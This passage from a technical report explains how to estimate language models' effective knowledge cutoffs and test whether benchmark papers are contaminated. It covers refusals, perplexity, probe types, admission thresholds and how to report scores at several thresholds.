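| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | March 2023 | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion) | July 2023 | September 2023 | June 2024 |

The smaller model's accuracy drops one to five months earlier than the larger model's, although the training data for both presumably ended at the same time. Smaller models generally learn less from each exposure, so they probably miss recent events that larger ones have learned. All six dates are earlier than the reported cutoff.

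Sources differ on the reported cutoff for gpt-oss. Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024, and its developer page, *gpt oss 120b*, gives June 1. The larger model's accuracy therefore drops about nine months before its reported cutoff.

### Partial cutoffs and refusals

Some models have more than one change point, and the first can come long before the reported cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell for events from February 2023 and again for events from December 2024, just before its reported cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may come from separate training stages, such as a first stage with data up to early 2023 and a later one with a more limited selection of newer text.

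Thirteen of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a change point in February 2023. They probably didn't all finish a training stage in the same month. The developers may all rely on sources that contain less material after that date, or the benchmark's later questions may be harder. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 3, Grok 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 have no change point that month.

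Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. If a refusal scores zero, dividing the average score by the share of questions answered gives the average for the answered questions. The last column below is a new estimate calculated this way.

| Model and date of events | Average score | Refused | Average when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, before February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7 percent | 1.75 |
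| Claude Sonnet 4, February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8 percent | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1 percent | About 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9 percent | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120b, after September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2 percent | 0.28 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 answered, it did equally well before and after February 2023, so its first drop comes entirely from refusing more often. It may still have learned less about the later events, because a cautious model refuses when it is uncertain. The answers gpt-oss-120b gave became much worse, which is better evidence that it had learned less. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 87 percent of all questions and scored so low throughout that the method found no change point.

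### The effective cutoff of a source

The term "effective cutoff" comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They defined it as the date of the version of a source, such as Wikipedia, that most closely matches the model. To find it, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For a text of *n* tokens whose cost in bits follows the formula given earlier,

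$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,\text{cost}/n}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity. They also used 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. As expected, the perplexity of the models they tested rose on news articles from early 2020, when the models' web data ended.

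The results for Wikipedia often differed from the reported dates. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of open training data for copies of the articles and found two causes of the mismatch.

One cause is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A crawl from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016, often on other websites. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The other cause is that deduplication missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers, so old versions could appear several times, while the newest usually appeared once.

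Deliberately repeating text in the training data can move a model's effective cutoff later. The Pile, an open training corpus, repeats its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched that month closely. When developers removed the repeats, the best match moved to an earlier date. The effective cutoff therefore depends on how many copies come from each period, as well as on the date of the newest copy.

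A model's perplexity is lowest on the version of a source it knows best, so the lowest perplexity doesn't show where the model's knowledge ends. A model that best matches an article's 2019 version may still know facts that editors added in 2022. In the Allen Institute for AI's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says the team could check its findings against OLMo's public training data but couldn't do this for closed models.

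*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to five newer models that had not yet been through post-training, and found a larger mismatch than in earlier models. OLMo 2 7B's training data ends in December 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia as of September 2018. Across 13 models, including earlier ones, the average gap was 2.71 years.

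Van Adrichem and colleagues proposed using verb tense instead. They gave a model the words "In 2021 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will", then repeated this for other years. They took the first year in which the present and future forms were more likely as the estimated cutoff, which was off by 0.85 years on average. They also tried two tests based on facts, one about specific events, but neither gave a clear date. The comparison somewhat favours verb tense, because Cheng and colleagues designed their method to date a model's knowledge of one source rather than its whole training set.

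### Why accuracy falls gradually

Even if the training data stopped on a single date, a model's accuracy on events would fall gradually before that date, because people keep writing about an event for months or years. Suppose that 10,000 articles eventually cover the Velmark election and 100 cover a junior minister's resignation, with half of each set appearing in the first month and the rest spread evenly over the next two years. If a model needs 75 exposures to learn either event, it can learn the election from the first day's coverage, but it can learn the resignation only if its training data extends at least 13 months past the resignation. On a test that mixes such events, accuracy would start to fall about a year before the cutoff.

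Coverage of papers usually grows even more slowly. If a model's training data ended in June 2024, it could contain thousands of articles about Toran's victory in March. The nitrogen preprint would be just as old, but few if any of the twelve papers that cite it would exist yet, so the model would probably have only the preprint and its abstract page to learn from.

### The dispute over GPT-5.2

Deaths of well-known people make good test events because some happen every month and nobody can predict the dates. Informal tests in 2026 used them to compare OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 has a reported cutoff of August 31, 2025, but its accuracy fell from about 50 percent to below 10 percent well before that and stayed low for about half a year. In an earlier test of this kind, it scored about half as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.1.

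The testers disagreed about the reason. GPT-5.2 may have learned little from the newer text, perhaps because a later stage of training went wrong, or post-training may have made it more cautious, so that it answers "I don't know" about deaths it could have dated correctly. One tester counted how often each model offered an answer and found that GPT-5.2's rate dropped less than would be expected if caution were the reason.

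A third possibility is that the model treats mid-2024 as the present. It might then answer that someone who died in 2025 is alive, even if its weights hold the date of death. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has behaved similarly, answering that the year could not possibly be 2026. No one has shown that this explains GPT-5.2's scores.

The three explanations predict different wrong answers: a wrong date, a refusal, or a statement that the person is alive. A tester who records only "incorrect" can't tell the explanations apart. Automatic marking can also miss the third kind of error. Pęzik and colleagues warn that their marking model might accept "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025" as a faithful answer about the boxer, who died that March.

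### Old answers that hide newer knowledge

Tests about Vietnam's provincial reform show that a model can know about an event and still answer as if it had not happened. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. They asked each question first on its own, then with "as of" and a date after the reform, and then with the reform named.

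Phan and Nguyen counted 20 models as knowing about the reform because, when the question mentioned it, they named the new province at least half the time. On plain questions, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of their answers, and GPT-5.5 always gave the old one. A tester using plain questions would have concluded that most of these models' knowledge ended before the reform. When the questions included only a date as a hint, six of the 20 answered every question correctly.

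Naming the reform in a question can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. MiniMax-M3 didn't meet the standard for knowing about the reform, but naming it raised the model's accuracy from 0 to 43 percent, probably because it guessed a plausible neighbouring province. Including a date reveals less, but it can also cause errors. It lowered the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 by about 20 points on places whose province had not changed, because the models moved some of them into a neighbouring province.

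Where the date appears also matters. When Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) and turned reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of addresses. Similarly, Van Adrichem and colleagues found that giving a model a year in its instructions changed the year it stated in 94.6 percent of trials, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7 percent.

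This problem arises only when the model has learned an older answer. Decades of text place these addresses in their old provinces, but no earlier text names a different winner of Velmark's 2024 election. Outdated answers should therefore distort results more on questions about office holders, laws or whether someone is alive than on questions about a new event.

### Tests on models with a known cutoff

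Researchers who train models only on historical text choose the cutoff themselves, so they can check how well these tests work. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. They gave it descriptions of 1,744 events from Wikipedia timelines and asked for the year and some further detail. They also tested Talkie-1930, another team's model with a 1930 cutoff. The table gives the share of events for which each model supplied both the year and the further detail.

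| Model | Before its cutoff | After its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, before instruction tuning | 0.9 percent | 0.0 percent |
| TypewriterLM, after instruction tuning | 6.2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Talkie-1930, before instruction tuning | 2.9 percent | 0.0 percent |
| Talkie-1930, after instruction tuning | 34.5 percent | 0.0 percent |

Instruction tuning trains a model to answer requests. It raised TypewriterLM's recall about sevenfold, even though the answers used for tuning came from text within the model's original period. A low score on questions about events can therefore reflect how a model learned to answer, as well as what it trained on.

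The low scores before the cutoff also make the near-zero scores after it less informative. If TypewriterLM's training data accidentally included text about 5 percent of the later events, and the tuned model recalled those events at its usual rate of 6.2 percent, it would answer only three or four of the 1,168 later questions correctly.

Luo and colleagues found some text from after the cutoff. They traced correct statements about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to serial publications catalogued under the year they began. A journal founded in 1890 could therefore pass a 1913 date filter with all its later volumes.

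They also measured surprisal, the number of bits per byte each model needed to predict descriptions of the events. Surprisal began to rise around each historical model's cutoff but stayed roughly flat for a modern Llama model. Measuring surprisal requires access to the model's probabilities but doesn't depend on whether the model answers questions.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, relied mainly on surprisal to test a model trained on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840. The main test text was a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, which describes events year by year. Some passages are harder for any model to predict, so Liu divided the historical model's bits per character, $h_M$, by those of a modern reference model, $h_R$:

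$$r = \frac{h_M}{h_R}$$

This ratio was 0.95 for events of the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.10 for the 1830s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s. It starts rising too early and rises gradually because the court chronicles that supply most of the model's Qing text end in 1820. Officials did not compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856. A book collection that runs to 1840 can therefore contain little about the 1820s and 1830s.

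Liu then trained two smaller models, one of them with 2.7 percent more text from later court records and other later books. The model with the added text predicted the history better from the 1820s on, and the two were almost equal before that. But when Liu asked for the courtesy names (formal adult names) of people born after 1840, both models chose the right one of four options 34 percent of the time, since the added text seldom gives such names. The new data moved the effective cutoff for court events but not for facts about people.

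These tests can miss small amounts of later text. Liu searched the training books and found prefaces from the 1840s and at least four whole books that were probably written after 1840, but none of the tests on the model revealed them.

### From famous events to specialist papers

Correct answers about unpredictable events are good evidence that a model trained on some text written after those events. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a reported cutoff of September 2021, but its scores in *LLMLagBench* did not drop for the last time until April 2022. One correct answer is weak evidence, since another model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff through guesses and marking errors. At that rate, a model would get three or more of the seven questions about a given week right by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

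Correct answers about Toran don't show that the model learned papers from the same month. The papers may come from a collection that ends earlier than the web pages, as in Olmo 3. Even if the nitrogen preprint was in the data, the model may not have learned its result. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the data covers March 2024, and assumes that a model learns the main figure of one in ten preprints it trains on. Correct answers about Toran could raise the chance that the data covers March to nearly 100 percent, but the chance that the model knows the 38 percent figure would rise only from 5 to about 10 percent.

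The gap can be large even within one event, as with the Vietnamese reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer named the new province for 68 to 84 percent of places whose province had changed. When a local district had a new name, they gave it at most 4 percent of the time. The official tables list both kinds of change, but news reports presumably repeated the provincial ones far more often.

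A model's failure on questions about events doesn't show that a paper was missing from its training data either. The model may have refused to answer, assumed an earlier date or needed more coverage to learn the event. Its developers may also have collected more recent science than recent news. OpenAI says the training data for gpt-oss focused on science, technology, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, which could partly explain the model's weak scores on news. An evaluator who took the model's September 2023 change point as the end of its data would treat papers from the next nine months as unseen, although OpenAI's stated cutoff is late enough to include them.

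## Choosing probes and setting the threshold for admission to an evaluation

An evaluator who wants to use the nitrogen paper needs evidence about that paper, not just about famous events from the same month. The admission threshold (a working term, not a standard one) is the amount of evidence the evaluator requires before testing a particular model with a particular item. The evaluator applies it to each pair of model and item because the same paper may be suitable for testing an older model but not a newer one.

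A test of prediction or discovery must use results the model doesn't already know, to avoid contamination. Other tests may work only if the model knows the result. A researcher who wants to find out whether further training made a model forget the nitrogen result must first show that the model knew it. The same applies to a study of whether models give false answers under pressure, since a model that never learned the right answer may just be mistaken.

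An evaluation makes a false admission when it uses a pair that its own rule should have excluded, and a false exclusion when it discards a pair that was fit to use. The same mistake in a probe causes opposite errors in the two kinds of test.

| Mistake in the probe | Test of prediction | Test of recall or forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the result, but the probe misses it | False admission: the model may answer from memory | False exclusion: the evaluator discards a usable paper |
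| The model guesses the result, and the probe counts this as knowledge | False exclusion: the evaluator discards a usable paper | False admission: a later failure looks like forgetting |

A probe can therefore suit one kind of test but not the other. Multiple choice seldom misses a figure that the model has stored, which helps in a test of prediction. But it also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, which would let papers the model never learned into a test of forgetting.

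### Six kinds of probe

| Probe | Version for the nitrogen paper | What it can miss | How a model can pass without knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title-only description | Give the title and ask for the method and findings | A result learned without its title | Guessing from a descriptive title |
| Question about the finding | "By how much does deleting *tavR* reduce nitrogen fixation?" | A stored result that the question doesn't bring out | Guessing a likely answer |
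| Cloze | The abstract with "38" removed | A result learned from other wordings | Using clues in the rest of the passage |
| Multiple choice | 12, 24, 38 or 61 percent | A result too weakly stored to recognise | Guessing, especially if the wrong options are implausible |
| Text probability | The probabilities the model gives to the abstract's words | A result learned from a differently worded text | Familiarity with the style or subject |
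| Open-ended elicitation | Ask in several ways for everything known about *tavR*, with thinking switched on | A result that no prompt brings out | Picking up a hint, or making many statements of which one is right |

Asking a model to describe a paper from its title alone tests whether it connects the title with the paper's contents, which may not be the knowledge that matters for the evaluation. In *PaperScorer* (2026), which is about predicting whether a conference will accept a paper, GPT-5.5 recognised many of the test papers, in line with its reported cutoff. But it didn't recall the acceptance decisions, and its predictions were no more accurate for the papers it recognised. Excluding every recognised paper would have discarded usable items. The probe can also admit papers that should be excluded, because a model can know a finding without knowing the paper's title.

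*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of research ideas, asked 21 models to recite each target paper's background and reference list. It scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the true text. The averages were only 0.014 for the background and 0.060 for the references. But Mistral 7B, the oldest model, scored up to 0.17 on reference lists by making them up. A reference-list score below 0.17 is therefore not evidence of memory, and a low score doesn't rule out knowledge that the model would express in other words.

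A direct question about a finding avoids this problem if the test depends on that finding. The answer should be hard to guess, such as the size of the effect rather than its direction.

Multiple choice makes recall easier, but chance is often the wrong baseline for the score. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models were trained, each with five possible authors. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42 percent of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. It had presumably learned what the authors usually work on and used that to infer who wrote each paper.

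The choice of wrong options also affected the results. For each paper, Gloire and Mitra shortlisted the fewest candidates who together received at least half of the model's confidence. The shortlist included the true author 84 percent of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields, but only 52 to 62 percent of the time when they worked on similar topics.

Text probability requires no answer from the model, but developers of closed models often don't provide the necessary probabilities. A high probability may also mean only that a text is easy to predict. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, address this by measuring each text's probability twice, once alone and once after another text from the same dataset. The added text usually makes an unseen text easier to predict, but it can disrupt the model's memory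 of one it has memorised. The score for a dataset of *N* texts is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

where $\Delta(x_i)$ is the change in the average log-probability of text $x_i$ when the other text comes first. The bracket counts 1 if the change is negative and 0 otherwise.

This score separated datasets that models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9 percent, compared with 75.7 percent for plain loss. For a single paper, however, it gives only a yes or a no, and Zawalski and colleagues needed about 100 texts for a stable estimate. Some unseen datasets scored as high as 60 percent. When the team trained a model on some questions from MMLU, the academic exam, the score also rose for MMLU questions left out of the training. A model trained on thousands of microbiology abstracts might therefore appear to have memorised the nitrogen abstract even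 if that abstract wasn't in its training data.

Open-ended elicitation can uncover knowledge that a plain question misses. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a reported cutoff of October 2023 when presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they changed its instructions to say that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They add that this could have been a guess, because the press had discussed a possible November visit in October. Extra prompting therefore uncovers more of what the model knows but also gives it more chances to guess correctly.

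### Baselines and matched papers

A raw score counts correct guesses as well as knowledge. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) hid the proper names in passages from arXiv and asked models to restore them. GPT-4o's accuracy was 39.5 percent on passages labelled as training data and 31.6 percent on passages labelled as unseen. If 31.6 percent is the rate of correct guesses, the earlier formula gives a stored share of only about 12 percent. This figure is uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data and the labels may be wrong.

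In Zhang and colleagues' cloze test, o4-mini filled in 49 percent of blanks from papers published after its cutoff, which is further evidence that a model can answer some probes without having seen the paper. An evaluator should therefore try every type of probe on a control group of papers too new for the model to have seen. Invented papers are another useful control, because a model that confidently reports the findings of one, such as the *tavR* preprint, is guessing.

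The probe papers should also match the test items in three ways:

- **Popularity.** Evaluators should count citations only up to the model's cutoff or, better still, count the texts that state the result.
- **Field.** Developers may repeat papers from one archive more often than papers from another, as in the Common Pile.
- **Date.** As with events, a model is less likely to know a paper published just before its cutoff than a similar one from three years earlier.

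The probe questions should also cover the same kind of fact as the test questions. If the test is about the size of an effect, whether the model can name a paper's authors is poor evidence for either admission or exclusion.

The simplest way to match the papers is to probe the test items themselves, as Wen and colleagues did. When there are too many to probe, a random sample of them is a good substitute. *IdeaScientist* probed ten papers drawn at random from those it used for training and testing. They matched well, but ten was too few.

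### Admission by date

A model's weights can't contain a paper that appeared after the model's release. Admitting papers by date therefore rules out even memories that no probe would detect, provided the evaluator uses the right dates.

Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on the reported cutoff. Developers publish it to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. It may also cover only the main training stage and leave out user feedback collected later, which adds small amounts of newer information. They recommend leaving a few months between the reported cutoff and the first test item, or using the release date instead. The release date is a strict limit unless the developer later adds new information to the model's instructions.

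The paper's date can also be misleading. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) tested a system that uses GLM-4.7, a model released on December 22, 2025, to propose research hypotheses. Choi counted a hypothesis as successful if it matched a paper dated after January 1, 2026, and 40 of 103 did. But some of these dates came from journals and conference proceedings, which can publish a paper long after its preprint appears. Only 27 hypotheses matched an arXiv paper, whose recorded date is always the first public one. If we count only these, the success rate falls from 39 to 26 percent.

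The main objection to admitting papers by date is that it discards many usable ones. The *IdeaScientist* papers date from January 1 to June 18, 2026, but developers released four of the five models between March and May. Using release dates as cutoffs would leave only three weeks of papers for Claude Opus 4.8, released on May 28.

*Reconstruction* gives similar figures for reported cutoffs. Of its 643 papers, 5.1 percent predate the cutoff of a Gemini model from early 2025, and 63.3 percent predate the estimated cutoff of a newer Kimi model. Excluding the papers that predate each model's cutoff would leave 610 for Gemini and 236 for Kimi, so the two models would be tested on different sets of papers. If models rarely learn the results of ordinary papers, most of the excluded papers would have results that the model doesn't know.

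Selecting questions by date also doesn't remove clues from the questions themselves. Paleka and colleagues examined yes-or-no forecasting questions that Dai and colleagues had generated from news articles. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80 percent of them correctly, because their wording gave away many of the answers.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* proposes a stricter version for future tests. Evaluators would record the model, the prompts and its forecasts before collecting the papers used to check them. This would prevent most leakage, but evaluators would have to wait months for a result.

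For tests that need knowledge, dates help only to exclude papers, since a model may not have learned those published before its cutoff.

### Admission by item-level probe

Probing each paper lets an evaluator keep older papers that the model doesn't seem to know. Wen and colleagues excluded a paper if any of their five models could describe it well from its title, so they evaluated every model on the same 40 papers in development and the same 87 in the final test.

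A shared rule like this makes comparisons between models fairer, but it changes the mix of papers. If five models each independently recalled a random fifth of the papers, only 33 percent would remain (0.8 to the fifth power). In practice models tend to know the same papers, so more would remain, but they would generally be the less discussed ones. Good performance on them might not carry over to better-known work.

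Wen and colleagues also set a generous limit of 80 out of 100. A paper on which Claude Opus 5 scored 75 would pass, though that is far above what the model can usually guess from a title. They could test the effect of the limit by repeating their analysis with limits of 40 and 60.

The more serious problem is that a failed probe doesn't prove ignorance. In the check for *IdeaScientist*, none of the five models recognised any of the ten papers. If a model would recognise a share *u* of all the papers, the chance that it recognises none of *n* randomly chosen ones is $(1-u)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with no recognition, at 95 percent confidence, is therefore

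$$u_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model recognises none of the ten papers, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of test papers it recognises is 26 percent. A model that recognised about 72 of the 277 test papers would still have a 5 percent chance of recognising none of the ten. To lower the limit to 5 percent, the researchers would have to check 59 papers per model, and to lower it to 1 percent, 299. Combining the 50 answers from all five models gives a limit of 6 percent, but only if the models recognise papers equally often and independently of one another.

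Even the 26 percent includes only papers the model would recognise from their titles. The check was unnecessary for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, before any of the papers appeared.

### Comparison of scores before and after the cutoff

An evaluator can check whether a model does better on papers published before its cutoff than on later ones, instead of testing its memory of each paper. This comparison measures whether memory raises the score, which is what matters most in a test of prediction. It can also detect an advantage from knowledge that the model never states.

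Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) used this check for *MATTER-OF-FACT*, a set of 8,400 claims from materials science papers, half true and half false. Models have to judge whether each claim is feasible. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the models also received the source paper.

| Model | Correct before cutoff | Correct after cutoff | Correct with the paper supplied |
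|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.1 percent | 66.4 percent | 71 percent |
| o4-mini | 69.4 percent | 70.5 percent | 96 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.2 percent | 66.1 percent | 100 percent |

Jansen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not significantly affect the models' performance. The last column shows how much a model could gain from knowing a paper perfectly, so readers can use it to estimate how much contamination the comparison could have missed.

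Claude was 1.1 points more accurate on the 6,130 claims from before the cutoff than on the 2,230 from after it. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference is about −1.2 to 3.4 points. Knowing a paper raises Claude's accuracy by about 34 points, so even a 3.4-point advantage would mean that it remembered the papers behind only about one in ten of the earlier claims. That would hardly change its overall score, and the conclusion would still hold.

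The comparison is much less informative for GPT-4o mini, which gained only about 5 points even when given the paper. The interval allows an advantage of up to 1.8 points, so the model could have remembered the papers behind nearly 40 percent of the earlier claims without the comparison detecting it. That would barely inflate its score, but reusing these claims in a test that requires the model not to know the papers would be a serious mistake.

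Both intervals are also too narrow, because they treat claims from the same paper as independent. In Choi's results, treating the 103 hypotheses as independent gave an interval of 30.0 to 48.5 percent for the success rate. Allowing for similarities within each of the nine topics widened it to 28.2 to 50.0 percent.

The main objection is that the comparison uses different papers before and after the cutoff. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, GPT-4.1 proposed up to five ideas for a topic at a given date. At least one idea matched a later paper in 74.4 percent of cases before the cutoff and 72.8 percent of cases after it, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (interval −5.3 to 8.5).

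Even by itself, the interval is consistent with a substantial advantage from memory. The researchers argue that it can't set any upper limit on the effect of contamination, because the two groups also differ in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty. Suppose that memory raises the earlier score by 10 points, but harder topics lower it by 8. The evaluator would see a difference of 2 points and might wrongly conclude that memory hardly mattered.

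Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with *SoundnessBench*, which contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Twelve models judged whether each proposal was methodologically sound, and on average they approved 73.9 percent of those that reviewers had rated low. The figure was 77.5 percent for proposals from 2026, counting only models with earlier training cutoffs. That difference is hard to interpret because the rate for all the models ranged from 67.2 to 79.6 percent across the five years of proposals.

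Ho and colleagues also removed method names and other identifying phrases to make the papers harder for the models to recognise. This test compares results on the same proposals with and without those phrases, so it avoids the problem of comparing different papers. Approval of the weak proposals rose by only 1.1 points. A model could still recognise a paper from its ideas, but recognition by name doesn't seem to explain the result.

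They can also tolerate more contamination than most evaluators because they report that models failed. A model that remembered the reviewers' criticisms would presumably approve fewer weak proposals, so memory should make the models look better than they are. A study that reports successful predictions needs a stricter threshold because memory would exaggerate its main finding.

### How many failed attempts are enough

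To set a threshold for individual papers, an evaluator needs three estimates. The first, $\pi$, is the share of similar papers that the model has learned, which the matched papers can help to estimate. The others are *d*, the chance that a model reveals a learned result in one attempt, and *k*, the number of attempts. If a model that hasn't learned the paper never gives the right answer by luck, the chance that it has learned the paper despite failing *k* independent attempts is

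$$P(\text{learned} \mid k \text{ failures}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)^k}{\pi(1-d)^k + 1 - \pi}$$

Suppose the model has learned 30 percent of similar papers and reveals a learned result in 20 percent of attempts. One attempt misses a learned result 80 percent of the time, so a single failure lowers the chance that the model has learned the paper only from 30 to 26 percent. Eight attempts in a row miss a learned result 17 percent of the time, so eight failures lower the chance to 7 percent. Ten failures would lower it to below 5 percent, and seventeen to below 1 percent.

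Real attempts are not independent, because a question that fails to bring out a stored result once will often fail again. Aijaz and colleagues found that when they sampled new answers, facts labelled as unknown nearly always kept that label. Suppose that the model reveals half of its learned results in 40 percent of attempts and the other half never. The average success rate for learned results is still 20 percent, but after eight failures the chance that the model has learned the paper is 18 percent, compared with 7 percent if attempts were independent. Further failures on the same question could not lower that chance below 17.6 percent. Rewording the question, supplying part of the abstract or switching thinking on may therefore help more than asking the same question again.

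Lucky guesses also matter, especially for tests that need knowledge. The table applies four thresholds to 1,000 papers, 300 of which the model has learned. The model makes eight independent attempts at each paper. On each attempt, it has a 20 percent chance of giving the right figure if it has learned the paper and a 2 percent chance if it hasn't.

| Test and rule | Papers admitted | False admissions | False exclusions |
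|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: no correct answers | 646 | 50 (8 percent) | 104 |
| Prediction: at most one correct answer | 844 | 151 (18 percent) | 7 |
| Recall: at least one correct answer | 354 | 104 (30 percent) | 50 |
| Recall: at least two correct answers | 156 | 7 (5 percent) | 151 |

Requiring two correct answers instead of one to count a paper as known makes the prediction test less reliable and the recall test more reliable. When one is enough, the 50 papers that the model has learned but gives no correct answers about are wrongly admitted to the prediction test and wrongly excluded from the recall test. An evaluator running both kinds of test could use papers with no correct answers for prediction and those with two or more for recall, leaving out those with exactly one.

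These figures assume a question that is hard to guess. GPT-6 Sol got directions right 83 percent of the time in *BioStudyBench*. If a model could guess correctly that often, and always answered correctly about papers it had learned, one correct answer would raise the probability that it knew the paper only from 30 to 34 percent. A correct numerical answer, with the 20 and 2 percent rates used in the table, would raise it to 81 percent.

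How strict the threshold should be depends on the size of the effect that the evaluator wants to measure. If a share *f* of the admitted papers are false admissions, and the model scores *r* on these and *p* on the rest, memory inflates the overall score by

$$\text{inflation} = f\,(r-p)$$

Suppose a model correctly predicts 60 percent of the results it hasn't learned and always answers correctly about those it has. Its score would rise by about 3 points if 8 percent of the admitted results were ones it had learned, and by about 7 points if 18 percent were. An evaluator comparing two models that differ by 20 points could accept either threshold, but one comparing models that differ by 4 points should use the stricter threshold and might need an even stricter one.

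### Reporting results at several thresholds

No single threshold suits every use of a benchmark, and the estimates behind it are uncertain. An evaluator can deal with both problems by recording the evidence for each pair and reporting the scores at several thresholds:

1. State whether the test needs knowledge or ignorance, and of which fact. For the nitrogen paper, this might be the 38 percent figure rather than the title.
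2. Record the first public date of each paper, including any preprint, and both the reported cutoff and the release date of each model.
3. Choose control papers that match the test items in field and popularity but are too new for any of the models to have seen.
4. Give every model at least two kinds of probe, in separate conversations from the test itself. Use several wordings, and allow thinking if the test allows it. Record refusals separately from wrong answers.
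5. Use the controls to estimate how often a model passes each probe without knowledge.
6. Choose the thresholds before looking at the test scores, then report the score, the number of papers and the uncertainty at each one.

These invented results for a prediction test show what such a report might look like. Each row adds a condition to those in the row above.

| Papers admitted | Number | Correct predictions |
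|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 71 percent (± 4) |
| Title-only score below 80 | 520 | 68 percent (± 4) |
| No correct answers in eight attempts | 430 | 65 percent (± 5) |
| Published after the model's release | 90 | 63 percent (± 10) |

A reader who wants strong protection against memory can use the last row, but its margin of error is wide. *Reconstruction* gives a real example of a finding that holds under a strict rule. On papers dated after the models' cutoffs, a system of several cooperating models recovered the target paper's idea 31.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.4 percent for the best single models.

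In the invented results, the 6-point fall between the first and third rows could come from removing papers the model remembered, but those papers may also have been easier to predict, since well-known results are often less surprising in hindsight. To estimate how much each contributes, the evaluator can give the same 600 papers to an older model, released before any of them appeared. If the older model's accuracy falls by 4 points between those rows, removing easier papers probably explains about 4 points of the newer model's fall, and memory about 2.
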